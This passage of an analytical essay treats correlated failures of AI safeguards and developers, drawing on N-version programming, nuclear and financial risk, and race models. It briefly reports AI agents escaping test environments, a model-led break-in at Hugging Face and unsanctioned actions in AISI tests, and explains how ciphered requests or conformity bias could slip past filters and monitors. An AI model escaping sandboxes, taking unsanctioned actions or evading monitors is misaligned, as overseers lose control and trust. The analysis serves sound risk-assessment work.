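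Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence. Their critics could still have been right that stricter methods reduce common failures, but neither side had compared two methods on the same problem. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than their critics suggested, concluding only that independence did not hold for this problem. Voting did help. According to their reply, groups of three programs failed in about 0.004% of cases, far less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

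### AI programmers make common mistakes too

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs that came from different agent systems and in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

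Many of these failures came from one geometric calculation. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It worked well against mistakes found in only one program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Many groups failed exactly 419 times because at least two of their programs contained the same mistake.

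*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and 12 models, so its result depends less on a single specification. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible with independent failures, and voting among five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

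Evidence from code-writing tasks gives some reason to doubt that a developer can make two independent safeguards by giving one model two sets of instructions. This evidence is indirect because writing correct code is a different task from recognising a dangerous request.

### One unknown failure rate for two safeguards

If an assessor uses one uncertain estimate for two safeguards, the safeguards' risks are related, as with the two developers that relied on one doubtful test method. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this problem for nuclear assessments in 1981, and engineers call it *state-of-knowledge correlation*.

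Suppose a filter and a monitor have the same unknown failure chance *p*, and that once *p* is known their failures are independent. The joint chance is then

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

If *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, the joint chance is 0.0001% in the good case and 0.25% in the bad one, which averages to 0.125%. Squaring the average *p* of 2.55% gives 0.065%, just over half that.

The error grows when the bad case is less likely but more extreme. If there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is 1.09%. Squaring that average gives 0.012%, but the correct answer is 0.10%, more than eight times higher.

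The algebra is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, but their variance is between inputs and does not shrink as the assessor learns more. Better tests can reduce the variance here, unless they all use the same weak attacks.

Assessors often make this mistake in simulations. A simulation that draws separate random values of *p* for the filter and the monitor reproduces the wrong answer, 0.065%. To get 0.125%, it must draw *p* once per run and use that value for both.

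Both problems can occur together. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, and a tenth of failures come from a common cause, the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.1 × 2.55% + 0.81 × 0.125%, or about 0.36%. That is five and a half times what multiplying the averages gives.

### From one reactor to a whole site

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled nearly all the emergency generators for its six reactors. Three reactors melted down. Explosions at some of them slowed emergency work at others, and hydrogen from unit 3 flowed through connected pipes into the building of unit 4, where it exploded. Connections between units also helped, since the one surviving generator, at unit 6, also supplied unit 5.

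Until then, most nuclear assessments had estimated the yearly chance of core damage at one reactor, assuming its neighbours were running normally or safely shut down. Suppose two reactors on a site each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of core damage, and a tenth of that comes from floods or earthquakes that would damage both. The chance of a double accident is then 1 in a million a year. If the two risks were independent, it would be 1 in 10 billion. Both single-reactor assessments could be correct without showing how likely a double accident is.

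After the accident, regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed methods for assessing several reactors together, and the IAEA published a technical approach in 2019. Assessors first separate the events that affect one reactor from those that affect the whole site. They then identify shared equipment and staff, and consider how an accident at one reactor could hinder the response at another. Finally, they estimate the chance of damage to one reactor, two reactors and so on.

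This is the closest precedent for moving from the risk of one AI model to the risk of many. An assessor could likewise separate a fault in one developer's filter from an attack technique that works on several companies' models. But a nuclear site generally has one operator and one regulator, who can inspect every reactor on it, while no one has comparable access to all the frontier developers.

Ma and colleagues report that the American database records common-cause failures within single reactor units, but that some assessments also apply the resulting factors between units. This may overstate the risk, because equipment in different units probably has less in common. Idaho National Laboratory is planning a small study to estimate separate factors for generators, cooling-water pumps and water screens. Similarly, an AI developer that measured a common-cause factor (β) of 0.1 between its own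 filter and monitor should not assume the same value between its filter and a rival's.

### A filter and a monitor on one base model

Suppose a developer builds both its filter and its monitor from the same base model. If that model can't read a certain cipher, a dangerous request written in the cipher could get past both. Both might also fail for a shared reason unrelated to the model, such as the developer having switched off all screening for a list of exempt accounts.

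The filter and the monitor can also fail together if the monitor sees the filter's verdict. Reid and colleagues describe "conformity bias", in which AI agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. A monitor that reads "the filter found no problem" may be more likely to approve the conversation. The developer can test for this by hiding the verdict and checking whether the monitor catches more problems.

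Eckhardt and Lee's average over ordinary inputs is less informative when attackers search for the inputs most likely to defeat the safeguards. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past both safeguards, it will rarely appear in ordinary use. But someone who finds it can send it repeatedly and publish it, and both safeguards will fail on close to 100% of those requests.

A developer can test whether the safeguards fail independently by running the monitor on attacks that the filter missed. Suppose the filter misses 100 of 10,000 attack attempts, and the monitor misses 12 of those 100. Both safeguards then miss 0.12% of attempts, even if the monitor misses only 1% of attacks overall. If the monitor catches all 100, it could still miss up to about 3% of the attacks that get past the filter, so both could miss as many as 0.03% of attempts. The result applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers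 tried.

A less accurate monitor can be the better choice. With a β of 0.1, a monitor on the same base model that misses 1% of attacks gives a joint failure rate of 0.11%. A monitor that misses 3% of attacks, but whose failures are unrelated to the filter's, gives 0.03%. Buying a model from another company may not give the developer this full benefit, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. A safeguard that works in another way, such as checking a customer's identity before allowing sensitive biological work, is less likely to fail because of an unusual phrasing.

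### Adapting nuclear methods to AI

The beta factor is part of a wider method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. For a nuclear plant, an assessor starts with an event such as a broken pipe and traces each sequence of successes and failures that could lead from it to a damaged core. The assessor then estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences.

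*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method for general-purpose AI, with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors look for possible hazards by working through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities and knowledge. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, then record their evidence and assumptions. Because historical data is scarce, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. The workbook combines these estimates into a report card.

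Some parts of the nuclear method do not carry over well to AI. An engineer can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may fail in ways its assessors never included in their diagrams. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. But a filter and a monitor are separate pieces of software, so an assessor can include both in a diagram without understanding the networks inside them.

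An assessor who gives each safeguard a broad range of failure chances must still judge how far the failures depend on each other. Suppose the assessor puts the failure chances of two similar safeguards between 0.1% and 1%. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is between 0.0001% and 0.01%. If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both (β = 0.1), that chance is between about 0.01% and 0.11%, so the two ranges barely touch. The assessor should therefore record the assumed β and the reason for choosing it beside the result.

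## Accounting for competition between developers

Developers react to one another, and a risk assessment can set off that reaction, whereas it can't change a flaw in shared training data. Suppose a developer correctly concludes that its new model is safe enough and releases it two months early. Two rivals, afraid of losing customers, then cut a month of safety testing from their next models. The early release has made the rivals' models more dangerous, and may do the same to the developer's own next model if it shortens its tests to keep up.

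### Risk that a system's members create

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish shocks that reach a system from outside (exogenous risk) from shocks that its members generate or amplify (endogenous risk). One of their examples is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently within moments of opening in June 2000. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and a thousand people walking at random seem very unlikely to fall into step. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the swaying grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then sharply when ten more joined.

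The 1987 stock market crash worked similarly. Funds holding about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value, followed formal rules that required them to sell as prices fell. Prices dropped about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. The rules called for roughly $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only $4 billion, which left a large backlog when the market opened on Monday. Selling as prices fall can protect one fund, but when many funds do it, prices fall further.

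According to Danielsson and Shin, endogenous risk appears wherever people both react to their surroundings and change them, as frontier developers do. They compare exogenous risk to roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel, and endogenous risk to poker. Anthropic's chief executive takes a similar view of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

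### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models how a race can reduce safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Team *i* has skill *cᵢ*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *cᵢ* − *sᵢ* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *sᵢ* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

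A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows everyone's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. That would give it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Undercutting the leader therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the safest level the leader can choose without losing the race is

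s = min(1, Δ/e)

A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival narrows the gap to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%, even though the leader's skill has not changed.

If the teams don't know even their own skill, they all choose min(1, *μ*/*ne*). The table shows the average chance of disaster in the model when *μ* is 1.

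| Teams and enmity | No team knows any skill levels | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every column. When all skills are known, the danger rises because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from a third to a sixth. Teams are safest when they know no one's skill, including their own, because a team that might be well ahead or well behind gains less by taking risks. But if enmity is moderate, teams are safer when they know everyone's skill than when they know only their own.

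The range of skill also affects the risk. If skill ranges up to 2 instead of 1, a team gains relatively less by cutting safety, and the chance of disaster with two bitter rivals who know everything falls from 67% to 42%.

The model's main lesson for risk assessors is that developers' safety levels can fall together even if the companies share no data, tests or suppliers. Evidence that the leading developer cares about safety is also incomplete without evidence about the size of its lead.

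### Objections to the model

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for real companies. Several of the assumptions behind them are also doubtful.

The model has a single race with a single prize, but AI companies release systems repeatedly and can respond to what they see. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds, in which unsafe developers risk setbacks and punishment. The time needed to win was crucial to the results. When the race can be won quickly, developers that ignore safety come out ahead at society's expense. But in some longer races, regulation that forces everyone to be cautious can leave society worse off by slowing useful progress.

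Safety may also help a company compete. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, lose little when a rival breaks its word and would all suffer from a race. Amodei describes a commercial version of this, the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence. Amodei also accepts that the race to the bottom is very real and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

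Two further assumptions probably make the model too optimistic. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality a developer in third place could cause one too. The teams in the model also know exactly how safe they are. If five real developers rely on the same flawed test, each could believe it has chosen a safety level of 0.9 when the actual level is 0.6. An assessor has to account for errors of this kind in addition to the effects of competition.

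### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains three commitments that depend on rivals. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
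| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

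Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead resembles the race formula, because it applies only while Anthropic keeps its lead. Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is level with its rivals and at least one of them has weak safeguards, and the model predicts the least safety in such a close race. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision open.

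An assessor can't say what Anthropic's future safeguards will be without assuming something about other companies. If rivals become more secretive about their safeguards, Anthropic's promise to match them could lapse even if those safeguards are excellent.

### How conditional rules can raise or lower safeguards

Suppose five developers have safeguards that score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If each copies any better safeguard that it can afford, and costs are similar, all five end up at 90. Suppose instead that each may weaken its safeguards as long as they remain better than the weakest rival's, which is a simplified version of the exception in OpenAI's 2025 framework. If the top four drop to 51, the average falls from 70 to about 51, yet all four could still truthfully claim to be safer than the weakest company.

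If two companies each promise to adopt strong safeguards only if the other does, both could end up with strong safeguards or both with weak ones, and neither would have broken its promise. The outcome depends on whether one company adopts strong safeguards first and whether the other can see that it has.

Developers can match a rival's safety measures more easily when those measures are visible. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Rivals would find it much harder to notice that a company had shortened its tests or checked fewer conversations. Competition may therefore improve the safeguards that outsiders can see while weakening others.

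Changes to one company's policy can also spread to others. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. They worry that some will use its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new reports that came with it. But they think the promise to match better safeguards encourages a race to the top, and they hope other companies copy it.

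### The antitrust suit

The evaluators were one part of a larger proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argued that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe. It called on companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay the same day.

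Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so by itself, and they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

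Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The suit's allegations are unproven, but they matter to an assessor estimating how likely rivals are to slow down together. A company that agrees with its rivals to slow down, rather than risk losing business by doing so alone, could be sued. Legal caution could also stop companies from telling each other about their safeguards, which would leave Anthropic with less of the evidence that Appendix A requires.

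### A six-week delay at Anthropic

In November, Anthropic slowed down by itself, which the subscribers say they accept. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy the model). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

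Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to study waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the whole industry.

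| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months |

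The six-week delay has little effect in the model because other research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect, but it is limited because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are very uncertain, and they all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Risk could still fall a lot even if capabilities are delayed only briefly. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, little of the benefit would come from the delay of two or three days. The forecast is evidence about timing, so an assessor would need separate evidence about the improved security.

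The effect of a pause on the race depends on what other companies do. A rival that continues at full speed gains six weeks, but one that is also pausing does not. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a test environment again. Followers may also slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill or steal. Rivals must also believe the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

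### Stating the risk under three scenarios

Since rivals could react in several ways, an assessor can define a few scenarios for their behaviour and estimate the risk conditional on each. A scenario should describe actions that someone could later check, such as "at least two of four rivals halve the time they spend on safety tests", rather than something as vague as "competition intensifies".

The table gives an example of the yearly chance of a serious failure for five developers. All the numbers are illustrative. The example treats failures as independent once the scenario is fixed, so it leaves out any correlation caused by shared data and tests.

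| Scenario | Assessed developer | Each of four rivals | At least one of the five | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals strengthen their safeguards | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| Rivals continue as now | 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| Rivals cut safety testing | 2% | 6% | 23.5% | 2.4% |

The assessed developer's own risk doubles in the last scenario because the developer would shorten some of its tests to keep up with its rivals. A developer that reports the same risk in all three rows should explain what would stop it from following its rivals, such as a legal requirement or a rule that its managers can't waive.

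The table also shows how a release can change the risk. Suppose the three scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% if the developer waits. If it releases its model early, rivals feel more pressure and the probabilities become 20%, 60% and 20%. The chance of at least one failure in the industry rises from 6.0% to 8.1%, although every number in the table stays the same. The developer's own risk rises only from 0.95% to 1.1%, so an assessment that covers only this developer would miss most of the added risk from the early release.

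In the example, the industry's risk is a third higher if the developer releases early than if it waits, but a single correlation would hide this. The correlation between the developer's failures and one rival's is about 0.005 if the developer waits and 0.007 if it releases early. Both figures look negligible, and the difference between them is small.

The correlation between companies can also change sign. Pressure to release makes several companies careless at once, but an incident at one company can make the others more careful, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. If both effects occur, they could average out to a correlation near zero, and an assessor might wrongly conclude that the companies don't affect each other. Past data are also a poor guide to what will happen under greater pressure, just as the swaying of a bridge with 100 people on it is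 a poor guide to how it will sway with 170.

### What AI assessors could take from bank stress tests

Bank regulators already use common scenarios. In a stress test, a regulator describes an imaginary crisis and estimates how much each bank would lose in it. The US Federal Reserve's 2024 test applied the same hypothetical recession to 31 large banks, with unemployment reaching 10%, house prices falling by 36% and commercial property prices falling by 40%. The estimated losses came to nearly $685 billion. This total is meaningful because every bank's losses were estimated for the same crisis, rather than one each bank chose for itself.

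Frontier developers have no equivalent stress test. Each chooses its own assumptions about rivals, often without stating them, so one company may rate its risk "low" on the assumption that the others stay careful, while another gives the same rating on the assumption that they don't. An AI stress test would need an outside body, such as a government institute, to write the scenarios and define a serious failure. Each developer would then estimate its risk over the same period in every scenario. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face had happened to it, which is one possible starting point.

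The regulator would also need a second round to account for reactions to the first. A simple stress test of banks leaves out their reactions, which can make a crisis worse. Danielsson and Shin describe a British test in which life insurers had to show they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended the test for several weeks, and in 2002 the regulator relaxed it because insurers trying to pass might have had to sell shares, pushing prices down further.

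In an AI version, each developer would therefore report both its risk and how it would respond to the scenario. Suppose one developer cuts its safety tests in the scenario, and three of the other four say they would shorten theirs too. The outside body would then rewrite the scenario with four developers cutting tests and ask all five for new estimates. It would repeat this until the answers stopped changing, or report that they kept getting worse.

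Developers might promise more restraint than they would show. Evaluators working inside the companies could check the answers against internal plans, much as bank supervisors do. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The outside body could collect each developer's answers separately so that rivals never had to discuss their plans with each other, but it would still need legal advice on antitrust.

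AI developers should not all be given the same method for calculating risk. For years, the Federal Reserve kept parts of its stress-test models secret, partly because it feared that banks would copy them and all miss the same risks. Developers could use the same scenarios and definitions but estimate their risks in different ways.

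## Combining the parts into one assessment

After listing the shared causes, measuring some correlations and writing scenarios for rivals' behaviour, an assessor still has to combine these findings into one estimate. The assessor can sensibly start by estimating the model's risk in each state of a common factor, then judge how likely each state is, combine the two, and vary the least certain inputs. Nuclear engineers work in much the same way, but the whole sequence has only been proposed for catastrophic AI risk.

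### From conditional risks to a total

In the ten-developer example, the common factor is a hidden training flaw. Each developer's yearly chance of a serious failure is 15% if the flaw exists and 0.26% if it doesn't. A developer's staff can estimate these two figures from what they know about their own safeguards, without knowing how likely the flaw is. The 5% chance of the flaw is a judgement about the whole industry, and someone else may be better placed to make it.

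The combined risk for one developer is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.26%, or 1.0%. About three quarters of it comes from the flaw. A developer that removed all its own faults would lower its risk only to about 0.75%, while research that ruled out the flaw would lower it to 0.26%.

The table shows what happens when the assessor changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | This developer fails | At least one of ten fails | At least three fail |
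|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 6.5% | 0.90% |
| Chance of the flaw is 1% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.18% |
| Chance of the flaw is 20% | 3.2% | 18% | 3.6% |
| Risk with the flaw is 5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.06% |
| Risk with the flaw is 30% | 1.7% | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| Risk without the flaw is 0.13% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 0.90% |
| Risk without the flaw is 0.52% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 0.90% |

A developer can probably measure the risk without the flaw better than the other two inputs, but that risk has almost no effect on the chance of three or more failures. A regulator worried about several failures at once should therefore spend its money on the other two inputs.

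Most assessments will have several common factors, which may be related. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the industry's tests can't detect the flaw. The flaw is more likely to have survived in that case, so the assessor puts its probability at 17% if the tests can't detect it and 2% if they can, which still averages 5%. The developer's risk is then 2.8% if the tests can't detect the flaw and 0.55% if they can. An assessor who treated the two factors as unrelated would get 1.0% in both cases, and would wrongly conclude that checking whether the tests work would reveal nothing about the risk.

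### Asking experts about the shared inputs

Nobody has records from which to calculate the 5%, so it has to come from experts, whose errors may also be correlated. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of the flaw. Four rely mainly on the same published study and answer 2%, 2%, 3% and 3%. The fifth has run different experiments and answers 15%. The plain average is 5%. If the assessor first averages the four who share a source, getting 2.5%, and then averages that with the fifth expert's 15%, the estimate is 8.75%. Neither figure is clearly better, because the fifth expert may be wrong. The assessor should publish both, because the second is 75% higher than the first.

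The assessor should question the experts separately, before they discuss the matter, and ask what evidence each answer rests on. It also helps to ask about events instead of correlations. Few people have any feeling for a correlation of 0.1, but an expert can say how likely a second developer is to fail in a year when the first one does. If each developer's overall risk is *p*, the correlation between their failures is

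ρ = [P(second fails | first fails) − p] / (1 − p)

With a *p* of 1%, an answer of 11% implies a correlation of about 0.10, and an answer of 1% implies none.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the assessor already knows. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists have used it. An AI assessor could ask experts to predict how many of ten models will fail an unpublished sabotage test, then compare their predictions with the results. But an expert who predicts test results well may be no better than others at judging a flaw that tests miss.

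Question wording matters more than usual because the probabilities are so small. A survey that groups every probability below 50% into one category, like the Anthropic survey that METR criticised, could not distinguish a 1% chance of a shared flaw from a 20% chance. In the example, that difference changes the developer's risk by a factor of eight.

### Updating after a failure or a quiet year

Suppose a rival developer has a serious failure. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the flaw. The assessor multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance of the observed event in that state, then divides by the total:

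P(flaw | rival fails) = (0.05 × 0.15) / (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.0026) = 0.0075 / 0.00997 ≈ 75%

The assessed developer's own risk for the year is now 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 0.26%, or about 11%, even though its model has not changed.

A year without a failure at any of the ten developers is evidence in the other direction:

P(flaw | no failures) = (0.05 × 0.85¹⁰) / (0.05 × 0.85¹⁰ + 0.95 × 0.9974¹⁰) ≈ 1%

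If the flaw would persist into the next year's models, the developer's risk for that year falls to about 0.4%. The table adds two cases in which the assessor knows more about the rival's failure.

| What the assessor learns | Chance of the flaw | Developer's yearly risk | Same risk if failures are assumed independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One rival failed, no news of the others | 75% | 11% | 1.0% |
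| One rival failed, the other eight did not | 46% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| One rival failed for a reason unrelated to the flaw | 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| No failure at any of the ten | 1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

An assessor who treats the 1% as known and the failures as independent learns nothing from these events, and so can never correct the assumption, however many rivals fail.

The fourth row shows why it is worth waiting for an investigation. If a rival's failure came from a switched-off filter, the news should hardly affect other developers' estimates. Many incidents are also much weaker evidence than a serious failure. OpenAI reports that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. If such an incident is only three times as likely when the flaw exists as when it doesn't, it raises the estimated chance of the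 flaw from 5% to 14% and the developer's estimated risk to 2.3%.

A year without reports is also weaker evidence when developers overlook failures. If they notice only half, such a year lowers the chance of the flaw to 2.4% instead of 1%, and the developer's risk to 0.6%. An assessor needs to know what a search covered to judge how many incidents it should have found. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its 141,006 reviewed runs covered.

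### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, it cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but raised the rating because it was less certain of them.

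Uncertainty can be a sound reason to raise a risk estimate. In the ten-developer example, a developer's risk can't be much lower than 0.26%, its level without the flaw, but it could be as high as 15%. Greater doubt about whether the flaw is present therefore raises the average.

The incidents behind the change came from several places, so they are not all evidence about a common factor. The Hugging Face break-in involved only OpenAI's models. It affected Anthropic's argument directly, by making Anthropic less confident in one supporting claim drawn from experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, and indirectly, by prompting Anthropic to search its own records.

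The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) happened at another organisation but mostly involved Anthropic's own model. ai.rud.is reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. It considers this incident the main reason for the new rating. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts. The incidents that Anthropic had found by then in Irregular's tests involved only Anthropic's models.

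Other organisations therefore discovered or disclosed much of the evidence, but most of the behaviour that directly concerned Anthropic came from its own models. The evidence from OpenAI's models contributed something, probably less than the AISI incident. Anthropic refers to the disclosures together in its stated reason, so a more exact division would be guesswork. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, a day after the period covered by Anthropic's report. Anthropic was right to include such recent news instead of waiting for the next report.

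Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* separates the causes more clearly, attributing the company's own incidents and the one at AISI to an operational security failure and two alignment issues, including motivated reasoning. The security failure is weak evidence about developers with different test environments. Motivated reasoning could be more widespread if similar training produces it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, raises another possible common factor, that frontier developers may all have crossed the same capability threshold.

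The size of the change is hard to interpret because, as thezvi points out, the ratings have no strict definitions. thezvi leans towards "medium" and finds a problem in how Anthropic combined its claims. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be lower than one of its parts, so the overall risk couldn't be "very low". In a review that Anthropic published in the report, Claude described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company".

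Anthropic corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons for a different reason. The missing filters were its own mistake, and according to The Next Web, discovering the mistake led the company to conclude that it was more likely to have similar problems it had not yet found. Such problems would all depend on the quality of Anthropic's internal checks, so an assessor should raise the estimated chance of undiscovered problems much more for Anthropic's other safeguards than for its rivals'.

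### How a fixed correlation failed before 2008

In 2000, the statistician David Li published a method for estimating how likely many borrowers are to default together. It uses a *copula*, a formula that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Li's version, the Gaussian copula, gives each borrower a hidden score with a bell-curve distribution, as Vasicek's model does. Banks and rating agencies used such models for securities built from many loans, often with a single number for the correlation between scores.

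The results depend heavily on the correlation. Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and a security loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. In Vasicek's model, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the chance of a loss from 0.01% to 2.3%, about 200 times higher, even though each loan's chance of default stays the same.

Data from calm years can make the lower figure look right. If the true correlation is 0.2, about 3.3% of the loans default when the economy is average (*M* = 0), 1.0% when it is fairly strong (*M* = 1), and 28% in a severe recession (*M* = −2.5). An analyst who has seen only average and strong years will think that the loans are barely correlated.

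The same thing happened when American house prices fell across the country. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's had put the five-year chance of default for one kind of triple-A security at 0.12%, and about 28% of them defaulted. The rating agencies had underestimated both the risk of individual loans and the correlation between defaults. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's lacked data on how mortgage securities default together and had asked its own analysts for estimates. AI assessors would have to rely on similar estimates.

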